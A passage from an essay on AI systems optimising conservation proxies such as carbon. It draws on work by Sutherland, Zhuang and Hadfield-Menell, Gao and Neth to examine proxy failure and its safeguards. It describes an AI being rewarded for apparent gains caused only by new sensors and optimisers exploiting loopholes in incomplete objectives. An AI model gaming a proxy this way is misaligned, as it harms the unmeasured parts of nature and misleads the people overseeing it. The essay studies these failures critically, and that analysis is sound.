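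The gaps are systematic, though. Sutherland and colleagues list the tropics, soils, the deep ocean and invertebrates among the least-recorded parts of nature. An objective built from these records would cover birds well but barely cover soil animals, and under the theorem's assumptions, optimising it would harm the soil animals.

More records also give people more to falsify. Sutherland and colleagues warn that AI makes it easy to fabricate convincing images and recordings in bulk. Someone could use them to make a threatened species look common where a project would harm it, or to claim gains that an earlier project never produced. Changes in equipment or survey methods can also be mistaken for changes in nature. When Britain replaced its main bird survey, researchers ran the old and new surveys side by side for six years so that they could join the two sets of figures. An AI system that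 received new sensors every year without such an overlap might be rewarded for apparent gains that came only from the sensors.

### What better counterfactuals would leave

Sutherland and colleagues stress that large amounts of data don't show what caused a change. To find the cause, somebody has to design a comparison. An AI system could help by pairing similar sites, choosing one of each pair at random to restore, and tracking both. A ministry could do the same, but it would have to resist pressure to pick the sites itself.

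Quintero Ossa and colleagues reward their program for choosing squares with a higher ecological value than the average of those still available, so a random choice scores about zero. This teaches the program to choose better than chance. Although the comparison looks like a counterfactual, it doesn't show that the chosen squares would have deteriorated without protection, which is what matters when evaluating a park.

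A sound comparison would deal with most of the baseline problem, including pasture that was regrowing anyway. It wouldn't account for anything the objective left out, since even a perfect estimate of the carbon gained measures only carbon. Owners of the comparison sites might also change their behaviour if they learned how the scheme worked.

### What revised objectives would leave

One of the two safeguards that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. At the abandoned mine, holding the other three attributes at 2 lets carbon rise to 94 and brings the goal to 6.6, compared with 4.6 when the system could reduce them. The difficulty is stopping a system from changing things that nobody has listed or measured.

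The other safeguard is to let people revise the proxy as conditions change. In the example, once carbon has reached 70 and the other attributes have fallen to 10, moving one unit from carbon to native species gains about seven times as much of the goal as it loses. People who noticed this would make native species the objective for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revisions can guarantee improvement if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. The guarantee lasts at least until the attributes are about equally worth raising. If the system may waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome. Combining revision with the rule about unmentioned attributes leads to the best possible state.

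Neth replies that people would have to measure each attribute, and how much it matters, to know which to include in the next proxy. They were using a proxy because they couldn't do that. I would worry more about a slow loss underground than about a marsh that anyone can see drying out.

Revising the objective also helps only after problems in the ecosystem become visible. If an introduced predator takes 20 years to eliminate its prey, people who review the objective every year will have little reason to change it until late in that period, and they can't bring the prey back once it is gone.

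### What limited optimisation would leave

Optimising the proxy less strongly avoids the bottom rows of the table. Capping carbon at 70 units keeps the goal at 11.2 and also reduces the incentive to look for loopholes. Gao and colleagues tried penalising a language model for departing from its original behaviour. In their setting, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve true quality for a given amount of change from that behaviour.

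It is hard to know when an AI system should stop optimising. Neth suggests halting when things start to get worse, but he accepts that the damage may appear late or have another cause, such as a drought. A cap on optimisation also doesn't correct wrong labels or baselines, so a system that mistakes savanna for degraded forest can plant trees in the wrong place on its first day.

Quintero Ossa and colleagues tested another form of caution by training one version of their program only on the worst quarter of its simulated outcomes. This brought no clear benefit, because the simulated disturbances were too mild to change any species' final risk category. Training for bad years requires a simulation that includes them, and planners easily underestimate how bad those years can be, as happened with California's buffer pool.

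If such systems only advise, a person can still catch their errors. An ecologist who knows a district's history may notice that the site proposed for a forest is old grassland. But a forestry ministry that has to report hectares planted has little reason to reject a plan that supplies them, whether its own staff or a program produced it.
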